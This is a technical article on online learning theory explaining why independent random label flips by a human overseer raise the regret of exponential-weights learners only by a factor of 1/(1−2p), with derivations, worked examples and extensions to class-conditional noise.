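# Why random overseer label noise costs only a constant factor in regret

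## Online learning from an overseer who sometimes errs

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies sequential decisions. In each round, a learner makes a choice, receives feedback, and adjusts before the next round. The theory usually makes no assumption about how the problems arise, so they may follow a stable pattern, drift, or come from an adversary who picks each one to do the most damage. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995) analysed the prediction of yes-or-no outcomes in this worst-case setting. Their learner combines the advice of several prediction strategies, or "experts", and they measure it by how far its expected number of mistakes exceeds the number the best single expert makes on the same sequence.

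Much of this theory assumes that the feedback is correct, but in practice it can be wrong. In web advertising, for example, a network fault or logging error can cause a click to go unrecorded (Resler and Mansour, 2018, *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*). The feedback may also come from an overseer, a person who marks each answer good or bad and sometimes makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random and affect fewer than half of the items, the learner can still find the best of its options, although it takes longer.

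### The round and the regret

Suppose the learner can choose among K policies, called the comparison set, where a policy is any fixed rule for producing an answer. Each of the T rounds runs in the same order. A problem arrives, and it determines which policies would answer well and which badly. The learner picks one policy and gives that policy's answer. The overseer labels the answer, and the learner updates its ranking of the policies.

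The true loss of policy i in round t, or ℓ(i, t), is 0 if the policy's answer is good and 1 if it is bad. The learner never sees this number. It sees the observed loss, which is the same quantity computed from the overseer's label, right or wrong. Regret is a comparison of two totals of true loss:

Regret(T) = E[ℓ(I₁, 1) + … + ℓ(I_T, T)] − minᵢ [ℓ(i, 1) + … + ℓ(i, T)]

Here Iₜ is the policy the learner picked in round t, and E is the average over the learner's random choices and the overseer's random mistakes. For example, if the best single policy would have given 3,000 bad answers in 10,000 rounds and the learner gave 3,400 on average, the regret is 400. Regret is relative to the best policy in the comparison set, so it can be low even if every policy in that set is poor.

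Regret is computed from the true losses, but the learner can learn only from the observed losses. Bhatt and Kostina point out in *Prediction with noisy expert advice* that this makes the task strictly harder than the ordinary one, because the learner has worse evidence but is held to the same benchmark.

How much the learner sees in a round depends on the type of feedback. With full-information feedback, it can compute an observed loss for every policy, including those it did not pick. This happens when all the policies give a yes-or-no verdict on the same item, because one label from the overseer scores all of them. With bandit feedback, the learner gets an observed loss only for the action it took. An overseer who grades a single drafted reply gives bandit feedback, since nobody finds out how she would have graded the other drafts. Resler and Mansour use two standard examples. An investor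 has full information because he can look up how every share performed, while a website that shows one of K advertisements gets bandit feedback because it learns only whether the visitor clicked on the one shown.

### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm for full-information feedback is exponential weights, or Hedge. It gives every policy a weight of 1 at the start. In each round it picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and afterwards it shrinks the weights of the policies that did badly:

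w(i, t+1) = w(i, t) × exp(−η × estimated loss of policy i in round t)

The number η is the step size. When the labels are correct, the estimated loss is simply the true loss.

For K = 100 policies and T = 10,000 rounds, the usual step size, √(ln K / T), is about 0.021, so one loss reduces a policy's weight by roughly 2%. A policy must incur about 215 more losses than a rival before its weight drops to a hundredth of the rival's. These small updates are useful when labels are unreliable. A learner that eliminated every policy a label contradicted could lose the best policy at the overseer's first error. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, make this point about rules that must fit all the data, since in the worst case a single wrong example leaves no candidate that fits.

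With correct labels and full information, exponential weights keeps regret to order √(T ln K), and no algorithm can improve on that order against every possible sequence. Increasing the number of policies K from 100 to 10,000 doubles ln K and raises the bound by only about 41%. Under bandit feedback, the best achievable order is √(KT), which is larger because the learner finds out about a policy only by using it.

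The dependence on T matters more. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well per round as the best policy in the set. Resler and Mansour give a version of the bound with an explicit constant, 2√(T ln K). For 100 policies and 10,000 rounds, this is about 429 extra bad answers, or 4.3 per hundred rounds. Over a million rounds, it is about 4,292, or 0.43 per hundred.

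### Random and systematic error

In the simplest model, an unreliable overseer reaches the right verdict but reports the opposite with probability p, independently for each label. This probability, called the symmetric flip rate, is the same for good and bad items. It must be below one half, because at one half the labels are unrelated to the truth, and above one half they are wrong more often than right.

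Real overseers may well err more in one direction than in the other. A tired reviewer probably misses faults in bad answers more often than she invents them in good ones. Class-conditional flips allow for this with two rates, where α is the probability that the overseer marks a good item bad and β is the probability that she marks a bad item good. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, define this model with the condition that α + β < 1, so one rate may exceed one half if the other is low enough. The quantity J = 1 − α − β, called the signal factor or Youden's index, measures how strongly the label still depends on the truth. When both rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p.

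Both models describe random error, such as when an overseer means to click "good" but slips and clicks "bad". The slip does not depend on which policy wrote the answer or on what happened in earlier rounds, so over time it affects all policies alike. Systematic error can favour one policy over another. Suppose a rater always prefers longer answers, and one policy writes long answers with faults in them while another writes short, correct ones. The rater favours the faulty policy in round after round, so extra rounds only move more weight onto it. An overall error rate can hide this difference, because two overseers may each mislabel 10% of items while one spreads her mistakes over all the policies and the other concentrates hers on one.

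Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, in *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, study how much damage errors can do when they need not be random. They allow any pattern of errors for which each policy's observed and true losses differ by at most C in total, and they assume that one policy never gives a bad answer. Even so, the learner's true loss is of order C log K at best. Their argument divides time into stretches of C rounds. At the start of each stretch, half of the policies that were faultless until then turn bad, and the overseer marks them good until the stretch ends. The learner cannot tell the two halves apart, so it errs about half the time, and an adversary can repeat this about log K times before only one faultless policy is left. If the errors fall on a fixed share of rounds, C grows in proportion to T, so this lower bound on the loss per round does not shrink as T grows. Exponential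 weights with a constant step size can do even worse, with a loss of order C²/log K.

### Why a flipped label is not zero-mean noise

Many results on noisy feedback assume zero-mean noise, meaning error that averages to zero given everything that happened before the overseer gave the label. Measurement error often has this form. In *Universal Prediction of Individual Binary Sequences in the Presence of Arbitrarily Varying, Memoryless Additive Noise*, Weissman and Merhav (2000) studied a learner that sees each bit plus zero-mean random noise. A 1 might arrive as 0.7 or 1.4, but on average it arrives as 1.

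A flipped label does not behave like this. A true loss of 1 can only err downwards, and the learner observes it as 1 − p on average. A true loss of 0 can only err upwards, and its average is p. One formula covers both cases:

average observed loss = p + (1 − 2p) × true loss

With p = 0.2, a bad answer has an average observed loss of 0.8 and a good one of 0.2. The error averages −0.2 for the bad answer and +0.2 for the good one, so it depends on whether the answer is good, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

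Under this formula, every policy gets the same upward shift and every gap between policies shrinks in the same proportion, so on average their ranking stays the same. For example, if p = 0.2, two policies with 200 and 300 true losses in 1,000 rounds will have about 320 and 380 observed losses, which reduces the gap from 100 to 60.

To get an estimate whose average is the true loss, the learner has to subtract p from the observed loss and then divide by 1 − 2p. This works provided that each flip is independent of the past. With p = 0.2, the learner records 4/3 for a bad mark and −1/3 for a good one. A bad answer is then recorded as 4/3 with probability 0.8 and as −1/3 with probability 0.2, which averages to 1, its true loss. The drawback is that the two possible values are now 5/3 apart instead of 1, and this gap grows without limit as p approaches one half.

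### The claim, and the meaning of "constant"

If an overseer flips each label independently with the same probability p below one half, a learner with full-information feedback can keep its regret on the true loss to order √(T ln K)/(1 − 2p), which is 1/(1 − 2p) times the bound for perfect labels. Resler and Mansour prove an explicit bound of 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2p) by running exponential weights on rescaled loss estimates. Bhatt and Kostina derive the same order from a more general analysis of noisy feedback. The factor is the same for bandit feedback, apart from logarithmic terms.

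The factor does not grow with the number of rounds, T, so the average regret still tends to zero. However, the factor need not be small. The table applies the explicit bound to 100 policies and 10,000 rounds.

| Flip rate p | Factor 1/(1 − 2p) | Bound on regret | Extra bad answers per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 429 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 536 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 858 | 8.6 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2,146 | 21.5 |
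| 0.45 | 10 | 4,292 | 42.9 |

At p = 0.49 the factor is 50, and until some 46,000 rounds have passed, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. A learner can make up for the noise with more rounds, but it needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many to reach the same average regret. This is four times as many at p = 0.25 and 25 times as many at p = 0.4.

Wrong labels also raise regret more than missing ones. Bhatt and Kostina find that an overseer who leaves out each label with probability e but never errs raises regret by a factor of 1/√(1 − e). Losing half of the labels therefore multiplies regret by about 1.4, whereas getting a quarter of them wrong doubles it.

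### Origins of the model

The coin-flip model comes from a neighbouring branch of learning theory. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits Angluin and Laird with the first study of it. Their learner receives a batch of examples drawn from a fixed distribution, rather than an arbitrary sequence, and has to find the rule behind them. They illustrate this with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from inspections that sometimes miss contraband or find it in the bag of a traveller who didn't put it there. The factor 1 − 2p already appears in their proof, where random flips multiply the gap between the right rule and a bad one by that amount, so the learner needs more examples.

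Weissman and Merhav (1999) brought random label flips into online learning in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences Relative to a Set of Experts*, and developed the theory further in *Universal prediction of individual binary sequences in the presence of noise* (2001). Their learner predicts the next bit of a sequence after seeing a noisy copy of the earlier bits, and it competes with the best of a set of experts on the clean sequence. Further work with Anelia Somekh-Baruch showed that the learner doesn't need to know the flip rate. Bhatt and Kostina also credit Weissman and Merhav with an early use of the method behind their own upper bound, which builds an unbiased estimate of the clean loss and feeds it to an algorithm designed for perfect feedback.

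## How unbiased loss estimates keep the regret bound

Resler and Mansour prove the upper bound for symmetric flips in their Theorem 2, using little beyond the usual analysis of exponential weights. That analysis works for any numbers the learner treats as losses, even incorrect ones. If the numbers are correct on average, the regret bound also holds for the true losses, and the noise affects the bound only through the average of the numbers' squares.

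### The estimator

Suppose for now that the learner knows p. Writing c(i, t) for the observed loss of policy i in round t, the corrected estimate from the previous section is

x(i, t) = (c(i, t) − p) / (1 − 2p)

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true loss, because c(i, t) averages p + (1 − 2p) ℓ(i, t).

With p = 0.2, each round's estimate is wrong, because it is either 4/3 or −1/3 while the true loss is either 0 or 1, but the errors tend to cancel in the totals. The two policies have about 320 and 380 observed losses in 1,000 rounds. Subtracting 0.2 per round leaves about 120 and 180, and dividing by 0.6 gives about 200 and 300, the true totals.

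### An inequality for any estimates

In round t, exponential weights picks policy i with probability q(i, t), which is the policy's share of the total weight. The following inequality holds for every policy k and for any estimates at all, provided that −η x(i, t) never exceeds 1:

Σ q(i, t) x(i, t) − Σ x(k, t) ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σ q(i, t) x(i, t)²

The sums run over all rounds and, where i appears, over all policies. The left side is the learner's regret against policy k, computed from the estimated losses. The inequality assumes nothing about probability or where the estimates come from.

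To prove it, follow the total weight W(t), which starts at K because every policy starts with a weight of 1. Each round multiplies the weight of policy i by exp(−η x(i, t)), so the total changes by a weighted average of these factors:

W(t+1) / W(t) = Σᵢ q(i, t) exp(−η x(i, t))

For any number y up to 1, exp(y) is at most 1 + y + y². Setting y = −η x(i, t) gives

W(t+1) / W(t) ≤ 1 − η Σᵢ q(i, t) x(i, t) + η² Σᵢ q(i, t) x(i, t)²

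Since ln(1 + z) is at most z, the logarithm of the left side is at most the right side without its leading 1. Adding up the rounds gives an upper limit on ln W(T+1) − ln K. There is also a lower limit, because the total weight is at least the weight of policy k alone, which is exp(−η Σ x(k, t)) after the last round. Together the two limits give

−η Σ x(k, t) − ln K ≤ −η Σ q(i, t) x(i, t) + η² Σ q(i, t) x(i, t)²

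Rearranging the terms and dividing by η completes the proof.

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) proves the same lemma and writes the condition as x(i, t) ≥ −1/η. Only very negative estimates can violate the condition, because they can multiply a weight in one round by more than the bound 1 + y + y². With flipped labels, the lowest possible estimate is −p/(1 − 2p). At the step size chosen below, the condition therefore holds once T is at least (ln K)/4, or two rounds for 100 policies.

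### From estimates to true losses

The next step depends on the order of events in a round. The learner computes q(i, t) from the labels of earlier rounds, and only afterwards does the overseer label the new item. Given everything that happened before the label, q(i, t) is a known number and x(i, t) averages to ℓ(i, t), so their product averages to q(i, t) ℓ(i, t). Averaging over the past as well gives

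E[Σ q(i, t) x(i, t)] = E[Σ q(i, t) ℓ(i, t)]

The right side is the learner's expected true loss. For policy k, the average of Σ x(k, t) is Σ ℓ(k, t). The left side of the inequality is therefore the true regret against policy k. This holds for any k, including the best policy in the set.

Resler and Mansour treat the weights as constants when they take expectations in this step, although the weights depend on random labels from the second round onwards. Their result is still correct. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* gives the full step for a related estimator. It first takes the expectation conditional on the past, then takes an outer expectation over the weights.

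The learner must choose a policy before it sees the label. Otherwise the label's error could affect both the choice and the estimated loss, which would bias the estimate for the chosen policy. Suppose two policies disagree on every item, p is 0.2, and the learner sees each label before choosing. If it always followed the policy that the label favoured, its estimated loss would be −1/3 in every round, but its true loss would average 0.2 because one label in five is wrong.

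### What the noise adds

The squares on the right side of the inequality do not average out in the same way. The average of x(i, t)² is (1 − 3p(1 − p))/(1 − 2p)² for a bad answer and p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)² for a good one. Resler and Mansour replace both with the simpler upper limit 1/(1 − 2p)², which gives

Regret(T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/(1 − 2p)²

The first term is large when the step size is small, because the learner then takes a long time to abandon poor policies. The second is large when the step size is large, because the learner then reacts too strongly to individual labels. The two terms are equal at η = (1 − 2p)√(ln K / T), where each is √(T ln K)/(1 − 2p). Their sum is the bound in Theorem 2:

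Regret(T) ≤ 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2p)

For 100 policies and 100,000 rounds, perfect labels give a bound of about 1,357 extra bad answers, or 1.36 per hundred rounds. At p = 0.2, the bound rises to about 2,262, or 2.26 per hundred. To bring the average back to 1.36, the learner needs 1/0.36 times as many rounds, or about 278,000. The table shows that as labels get worse, the estimates spread out and the step size shrinks.

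| Flip rate p | Estimate after a bad mark | Estimate after a good mark | Step size for T = 100,000 | Rounds needed for the noiseless average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0068 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.0054 | 156,250 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.0041 | 277,778 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.0027 | 625,000 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 0.0014 | 2,500,000 |

The bound is somewhat pessimistic because 1/(1 − 2p)² overstates the average square of the loss estimate. At p = 0.2 it equals 2.78, but the exact average is 1.44 for a bad answer and 0.44 for a good one. Tuning the step size using 1.44 instead of 2.78 would lower the bound from 2,262 to about 1,631. The reduction grows with p but never exceeds a factor of two, so the bound still increases in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p) as p approaches one half.

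### When the learner does not know p

In practice, the overseer's error rate may be unknown. Theorem 4 of Resler and Mansour shows that the learner can do without it by using the observed losses as they are, setting x(i, t) = c(i, t), with a step size of √(ln K / T). These estimates are biased, but the regret bound is the same.

The proof starts from the same inequality. Observed losses are never negative, so its condition always holds, and their squares are at most 1. This gives

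E[Σ q(i, t) c(i, t)] − E[Σ c(k, t)] ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT = 2√(T ln K)

The left side is the expected regret on the observed losses. Given the past, each c(i, t) averages p + (1 − 2p) ℓ(i, t). The learner's probabilities add up to 1 in every round, so the shift p adds pT to its total loss over the T rounds. It also adds pT to the total of policy k, and the two cancel. This leaves

(1 − 2p) × Regret(T) ≤ 2√(T ln K)

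and dividing by 1 − 2p gives the bound. In the running example, the expected regret on observed losses is at most 1,357, so the true regret is at most 1,357/0.6, or 2,262.

The preprint's statement of Theorem 4 mistakenly gives the step size from Theorem 2, (1 − 2p)√(ln K / T), which a learner could not compute without knowing p. The appendix proof uses the correct value, √(ln K / T). With the printed step size, the same argument yields only the weaker bound (1 + 1/(1 − 2p)²)√(T ln K). For 100 policies and 100,000 rounds, this bound is slightly worse at p = 0.2, at about 2,564, but at p = 0.4 it is 17,644 instead of 6,786.

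The same idea appears in learning from a fixed batch of data, where random label flips don't change how candidate rules rank by average error. The survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) covers this property in its discussion of empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule with the fewest errors on the data.

The learner still needs to know T to set its step size. If it doesn't know T, it can restart the algorithm in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, with a step size suited to each block's length. The blocks' bounds add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for known T, whatever the flip rate.

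### Correction as a change of step size

The corrected learner and the learner with raw labels have the same bound because they are the same learner. After t rounds of correction, the weight of policy i is

exp(−η Σ x(i, s)) = exp(ηpt/(1 − 2p)) × exp(−(η/(1 − 2p)) Σ c(i, s))

where the sums run over rounds 1 to t. The first factor on the right is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on any policy's share of the total. The second factor is the weight that raw labels would produce with a step size of η/(1 − 2p). If η is the step size from Theorem 2, then η/(1 − 2p) is √(ln K / T), the step size in the proof of Theorem 4. On any sequence of labels, the two learners therefore choose among the policies with identical probabilities in every round.

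At p = 0.2, with 100 policies and 100,000 rounds, the corrected learner multiplies a policy's weight by 0.9946 after a bad mark and by 1.0014 after a good one. The learner that uses raw labels multiplies the weight by 0.9932 after a bad mark and leaves it unchanged after a good one. In both cases, a policy with a bad mark loses about 0.68% of its weight relative to a policy with a good mark.

Correction also doesn't make the evidence clearer, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. In the example with 200 and 300 true losses, suppose the overseer's errors on the two policies are independent. The gap between the observed totals is then about 60, with a standard deviation of 18. Correction multiplies both by 5/3, giving a gap of about 100 with a standard deviation of 30.

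A wrong guess about p is therefore harmless if the learner uses the same guess in the estimator and in the step size, because the guess cancels. Even a badly chosen step size does limited damage. With raw labels, doubling or halving the step size from √(ln K / T) raises the bound by 25%.

The learner does need to know that p is below one half. If p were 0.8, the estimator would turn a bad mark into −1/3 and a good mark into 4/3, the reverse of the values at p = 0.2, and the corrected learner would do just as well as it does there. A learner that used the labels without correction would move its weight towards the worst policy. The equivalence also relies on the flip rate being the same for good and bad items; the next section covers unequal rates.

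### Which kinds of independence matter

The proof requires each label to be fresh, meaning that the chance of an error is p whatever happened earlier. An overall error rate of 20% is not enough. Suppose that, with probability 0.2, the overseer misreads her instructions before the first round and reverses every label from then on. Each label on its own is wrong with probability 0.2. The learner chooses between one policy that is always right and one that is always wrong. If the overseer read her instructions correctly, the learner settles on the right policy. Otherwise the labels favor the wrong policy, and almost every answer is bad. Expected regret is about 0.2T, or 20,000 in 100,000 rounds, so the average per round stays near 0.2 however long the run continues.

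Reused labels do less harm. Suppose each question comes up m times in a row, and the overseer labels it once and reuses that label. A learner that updates its weights once per question is in effect playing T/m rounds with losses m times as large, so its regret bound is √m times as large. If 1,000 questions are asked 100 times each, the learner gets 100,000 labels from only 1,000 separate judgments, and the bound at p = 0.2 is about 22,620 instead of 2,262.

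Freshness restricts the overseer's errors but not the choice of items, so an adversary may look at all the earlier labels and the learner's current weights before choosing the next item, as long as it can't foresee whether the overseer will err on it. Against such an adversary, the proof bounds the largest expected gap between the learner and any single policy, which Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) call pseudo-regret in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*. Pseudo-regret compares the learner to the same policy in every run, while ordinary regret uses whichever policy did best in each run. If the items do not depend on the labels, the two measures are the same.

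Errors on different policies in the same round do not have to be independent. When every policy gives a yes-or-no verdict on one item, one overseer error reverses all their observed losses. Suppose one policy is wrong, another is right, and the error rate p is 0.2. Their estimated losses are 4/3 and −1/3 with probability 0.8, and −1/3 and 4/3 with probability 0.2, so they average to the true losses of 1 and 0. The proof uses only the averages of the estimates and of their squares, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other. The guarantee is therefore the same whether one noisy label scores 100 policies or each policy gets a separate noisy label.

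Using raw labels requires the same flip rate for all policies in a round, because the shift p cancels only if it is the same for every policy. The section on flip rates that vary by item covers cases where this condition fails.

### Regret in a single run

The bounds so far apply to the average over many runs, so they allow some runs to be very bad. For example, the expected regret over 100,000 rounds would be 2,262 if regret were zero in about 97.7% of runs and 100,000 in the rest. Someone who trains a system only once would want a guarantee for that run.

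The argument with raw labels extends easily because regret on the observed losses is at most 2√(T ln K) in every run, not only on average. The true regret can exceed 1/(1 − 2p) times this bound for two reasons. The overseer's errors may happen to make the policies the learner used look better than they were, or the learner's random choices may turn out worse than expected under its probabilities. Each effect is a martingale, a sum of steps that average zero given the past.

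The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a sum can drift. In the form given in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), if no step is larger than B, the probability of drifting by a or more in T rounds is at most 2 exp(−a²/(2B²T)). The drift is therefore of order √T, like the regret bound itself. A slightly sharper form of the inequality, which uses the width of the interval each step can fall in, gives the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret in a single run is at most

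[2√(T ln K) + √(2T ln(2K/δ))]/(1 − 2p) + √(T ln(2/δ)/2)

The term with ln(2K/δ) covers the overseer's errors, and the last term covers the learner's own random choices. For 100 policies, 100,000 rounds and p = 0.2, the bound at 95% confidence is 2,262 + 2,147 + 429, or about 4,838. This is roughly twice the bound on expected regret. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the bound only to about 5,483.

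This version also holds for an adversary that reacts to earlier labels, even when the learner must compete with the policy that turns out best in that run. That policy isn't determined beforehand, so the bound has to cover all K policies, which is why K appears in ln(2K/δ). If the items are fixed in advance, the best policy is too, so ln(2/δ) is enough and the bound at 95% confidence falls to about 4,123.

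With perfect labels, the only randomness is in the learner's choices. *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (2014) gives the standard extra term for this case as √(T ln(1/δ)), and *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) reports a total of order √(T ln(K/δ)). The bound for flipped labels is of this order times 1/(1 − 2p), so it depends on the noise in the same way for a single run as for average regret.

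### Other zero-mean noise

The proof of Theorem 2 uses flips only to construct an unbiased estimate. Suppose instead that the learner observes each true loss plus an error that averages zero given the past, is never larger than b in size, and has a variance of at most σ². No correction is then necessary. The average square of an observation is at most 1 + σ², and the same steps give

Regret(T) ≤ 2√((1 + σ²) T ln K)

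provided that T is at least b² ln K/(1 + σ²). An error spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3 and raises the bound by about 15%. After correction, flipped labels are another instance of this model, with σ² = p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)². At p = 0.2 the variance is 0.44, which gives the sharper bound of 1,631 again.

*Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2022) extends the principle to a harder benchmark, where the policy the learner is compared with may change over time. Its regret bound holds for any noisy loss whose expected value, given the past, equals the true loss.

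The noise can also be unbounded. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Local Differential Privacy* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025) studies data holders who protect privacy by adding Gaussian noise to each round's scores before sharing them. A classical algorithm adds up the noisy scores and follows whichever policy is ahead. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the scores do not depend on it, the algorithm's expected regret is at most (σ + 2/σ)√(2T ln K). This bound is lowest at σ = √2, where it equals 4√(T ln K). Less noise makes the bound worse, because the algorithm relies on noise to keep its choices from changing with every small change in the scores. For large σ, the bound grows in proportion to σ, just as the bound for flips grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p). Jacobsen and Fawaz credit Bhatt and Kostina (2025) with a matching lower bound for Gaussian noise. Bhatt and Kostina's *Prediction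 with expert advice under additive noise* also gives sharp bounds for uniform noise.

Moulin and colleagues assume only that the average square of each loss, given the past, is at most some number θ. They construct an algorithm that has regret of order √(θT ln K) and does not need θ as an input. For corrected flips, θ is at most 1/(1 − 2p)², which gives the familiar order √(T ln K)/(1 − 2p). Rare, enormous losses can dominate the bounds of earlier adaptive algorithms, but not theirs. For example, a loss that equals √n with probability 1/n and is otherwise 0 has an average square of 1, but the largest of n such independent losses is at least √n/2 on average. With one such loss for every policy in every round, n is KT, so a bound that includes the largest loss is of order √(KT) rather than √(T ln K).

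If the average squared loss can be infinite, regret no longer grows like √T. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume a bound θ only on the average of the loss's size raised to the power 1 + a, for some a between 0 and 1. They show that the best achievable regret is of order (θT)^(1/(1+a)) × (ln K)^(a/(1+a)). At a = 1 this is √(θT ln K), but at a = 1/2 the regret grows like T^(2/3). When labels are flipped at a fixed rate below one half, the average square is always finite, because the corrected estimate takes only two finite values.

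## Corrected losses when the two kinds of error have different rates

With a symmetric flip rate, the learner can rank the policies by raw labels. This ranking can be wrong when the overseer errs more often on good items than on bad ones.

Suppose each policy judges an item "good" or "bad", and the overseer then labels the same item. A policy's true loss is 1 if its judgment is wrong and 0 if it is right. As before, the overseer marks a good item bad with probability α and a bad item good with probability β, and the signal factor J = 1 − α − β is positive.

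### Two equations in two unknowns

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss with a corrected loss, which uses the two rates to cancel the noise on average. For a given verdict, let ℓ(good) be its loss if the item is good and ℓ(bad) its loss if the item is bad. The learner needs two numbers, C(good) to record after a "good" label and C(bad) to record after a "bad" label. Their average has to be right for both kinds of item:

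(1 − α) C(good) + α C(bad) = ℓ(good)

β C(good) + (1 − β) C(bad) = ℓ(bad)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − β and the second by α, then subtracting, removes C(bad). The factor left in front of C(good) is (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ, which equals J. Removing C(good) in the same way gives the other number:

C(good) = [(1 − β) ℓ(good) − α ℓ(bad)] / J

C(bad) = [(1 − α) ℓ(bad) − β ℓ(good)] / J

If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, then J = 0.6. A verdict of "good" has ℓ(good) = 0 and ℓ(bad) = 1, so the learner records a corrected loss of −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 after a "good" label and 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, after a "bad" one.

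| Verdict | Recorded after a "good" label | Recorded after a "bad" label | Average if the item is good | Average if the item is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.5 | 1.17 | 0 | 1 |
| "Bad" | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that a corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is. The negative values are needed to balance the overseer's mistakes. A correct verdict of "good" has a corrected loss of −0.5 on the 70% of good items that the overseer labels correctly, which offsets its loss of 1.17 on the 30% that the overseer mislabels.

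No recorded value exceeds 1/J in magnitude, so the exponential-weights proof still applies and bounds the regret by 2√(T ln K)/J. At J = 0.6, this equals the bound for a symmetric flip rate of 0.2.

The method extends to ratings with more than two grades. In *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression under Label Noise*, Garg and Manwani (2019) put the probability of each observed grade given each true grade in a matrix, and multiply the original losses by the inverse of that matrix. In their example with four grades, each wrong grade has probability 0.15 divided by its distance from the true grade. If the loss is the distance between the predicted and true grades, a prediction of 1 has a corrected loss of about −0.63 when the observed grade is 1 and about 3.62 when it is 4.

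### What happens without correction

Raw labels penalise the two kinds of mistake unequally. On a good item, a right verdict has an average observed loss of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7. On a bad item, the averages are 0.1 and 0.9. Rejecting a good item therefore adds 1 − 2α = 0.4 to a policy's average observed loss, while accepting a bad item adds 1 − 2β = 0.8.

Suppose policy A wrongly rejects a good item in 15% of rounds and makes no other mistakes, while policy B wrongly accepts a bad item in 10% of rounds and makes no other mistakes. Policy B is better, but A's average observed loss is only 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 above that of a perfect policy, while B's is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 above it. A learner that uses raw labels therefore settles on A and loses 0.05 more per round than it would with B, for as long as it runs. Over 100,000 rounds, that adds 5,000 wrong verdicts.

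If both rates are below one half, every mistake raises the average observed loss, so a policy that never errs still has the lowest. Only imperfect policies can be ranked in the wrong order. If one rate is above one half, a perfect policy can rank below an imperfect one. With α = 0.6 and β = 0, for example, a wrongful rejection lowers the average observed loss by 0.2, so a policy that rejects everything looks better than a perfect one.

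Such one-sided errors occur in practice. *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes biochemical data in which some protein variants are known to work and the rest are unlabelled. If the learner treats unlabelled variants as bad, β is zero, but α can be large.

Correction restores the ranking by giving the two labels different weights. In the table, a "good" label puts the policies that said "bad" 2 points behind the others, while a "bad" label puts the policies that said "good" about 1.33 points behind. In general, these gaps are (1 + α − β)/J and (1 − α + β)/J. Exponential weights depend only on gaps between policies, so the learner could equally well count each policy's disagreements with the label, weighting each one by 0.6 if the label is "good" and 0.4 if it is "bad". Natarajan and colleagues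 prove that this weighted count averages to J/2 times the true loss plus a term that is the same for every policy. A wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance therefore each add 0.3 on average.

The ratio of the two weights depends only on the difference α − β, so a learner that knows this difference can rank the policies correctly without knowing either rate. When the rates are equal, the weights are equal too, so symmetric flips need no correction.

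### The shift in the decision threshold

The same distortion appears when a learner estimates how likely an item is to be good from its features. Suppose the items come from a fixed distribution. The chance that the overseer marks an item good is β + J times the chance that it is good. A learner trained to match raw labels accepts an item when the first chance is above 0.5, which means that the second must be above

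(0.5 − β) / J = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The threshold has moved from 0.5 to 0.67, whereas symmetric flips would leave it at 0.5. If an item has a 60% chance of being good, the overseer marks it good only 46% of the time, so the learner rejects it. Rejecting such items is wrong 60% of the time, while accepting them would be wrong 40% of the time.

A learner that can estimate the chance of a "good" label can accept items whose estimate is above 0.4 instead of 0.5. The noise does not change the order of the items, because an item that is more likely to be good is also more likely to be labeled "good". *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) uses this property to learn a scoring function directly from noisy labels, which leaves only the threshold to find.

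### When the overseer grades the learner's own answer

Correction is unnecessary if the policies produce answers and the overseer grades them. Let the true reward be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the observed reward be 1 if the overseer marks the answer good. A good answer then has an average observed reward of 1 − α and a bad one β, so

average observed reward = β + J × true reward

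The shift β is the same for every policy, and every gap shrinks by the same factor J, so the better policy still has the higher average observed reward even though the overseer's two error rates differ. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a policy whose answers are good 85% of the time has an average observed reward of 0.61, and one whose answers are good 90% of the time has 0.64.

In this case, every mistake a policy makes is a bad answer, which the overseer marks good with probability β. When policies give verdicts instead, they can be wrong about good items or bad ones, and the overseer's error rate differs between the two.

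The cancellation argument for raw labels therefore also holds with J in place of 1 − 2p. With full information, the regret is at most 2√(T ln K)/J. Under bandit feedback, an algorithm's true regret is at most its regret on observed losses divided by J.

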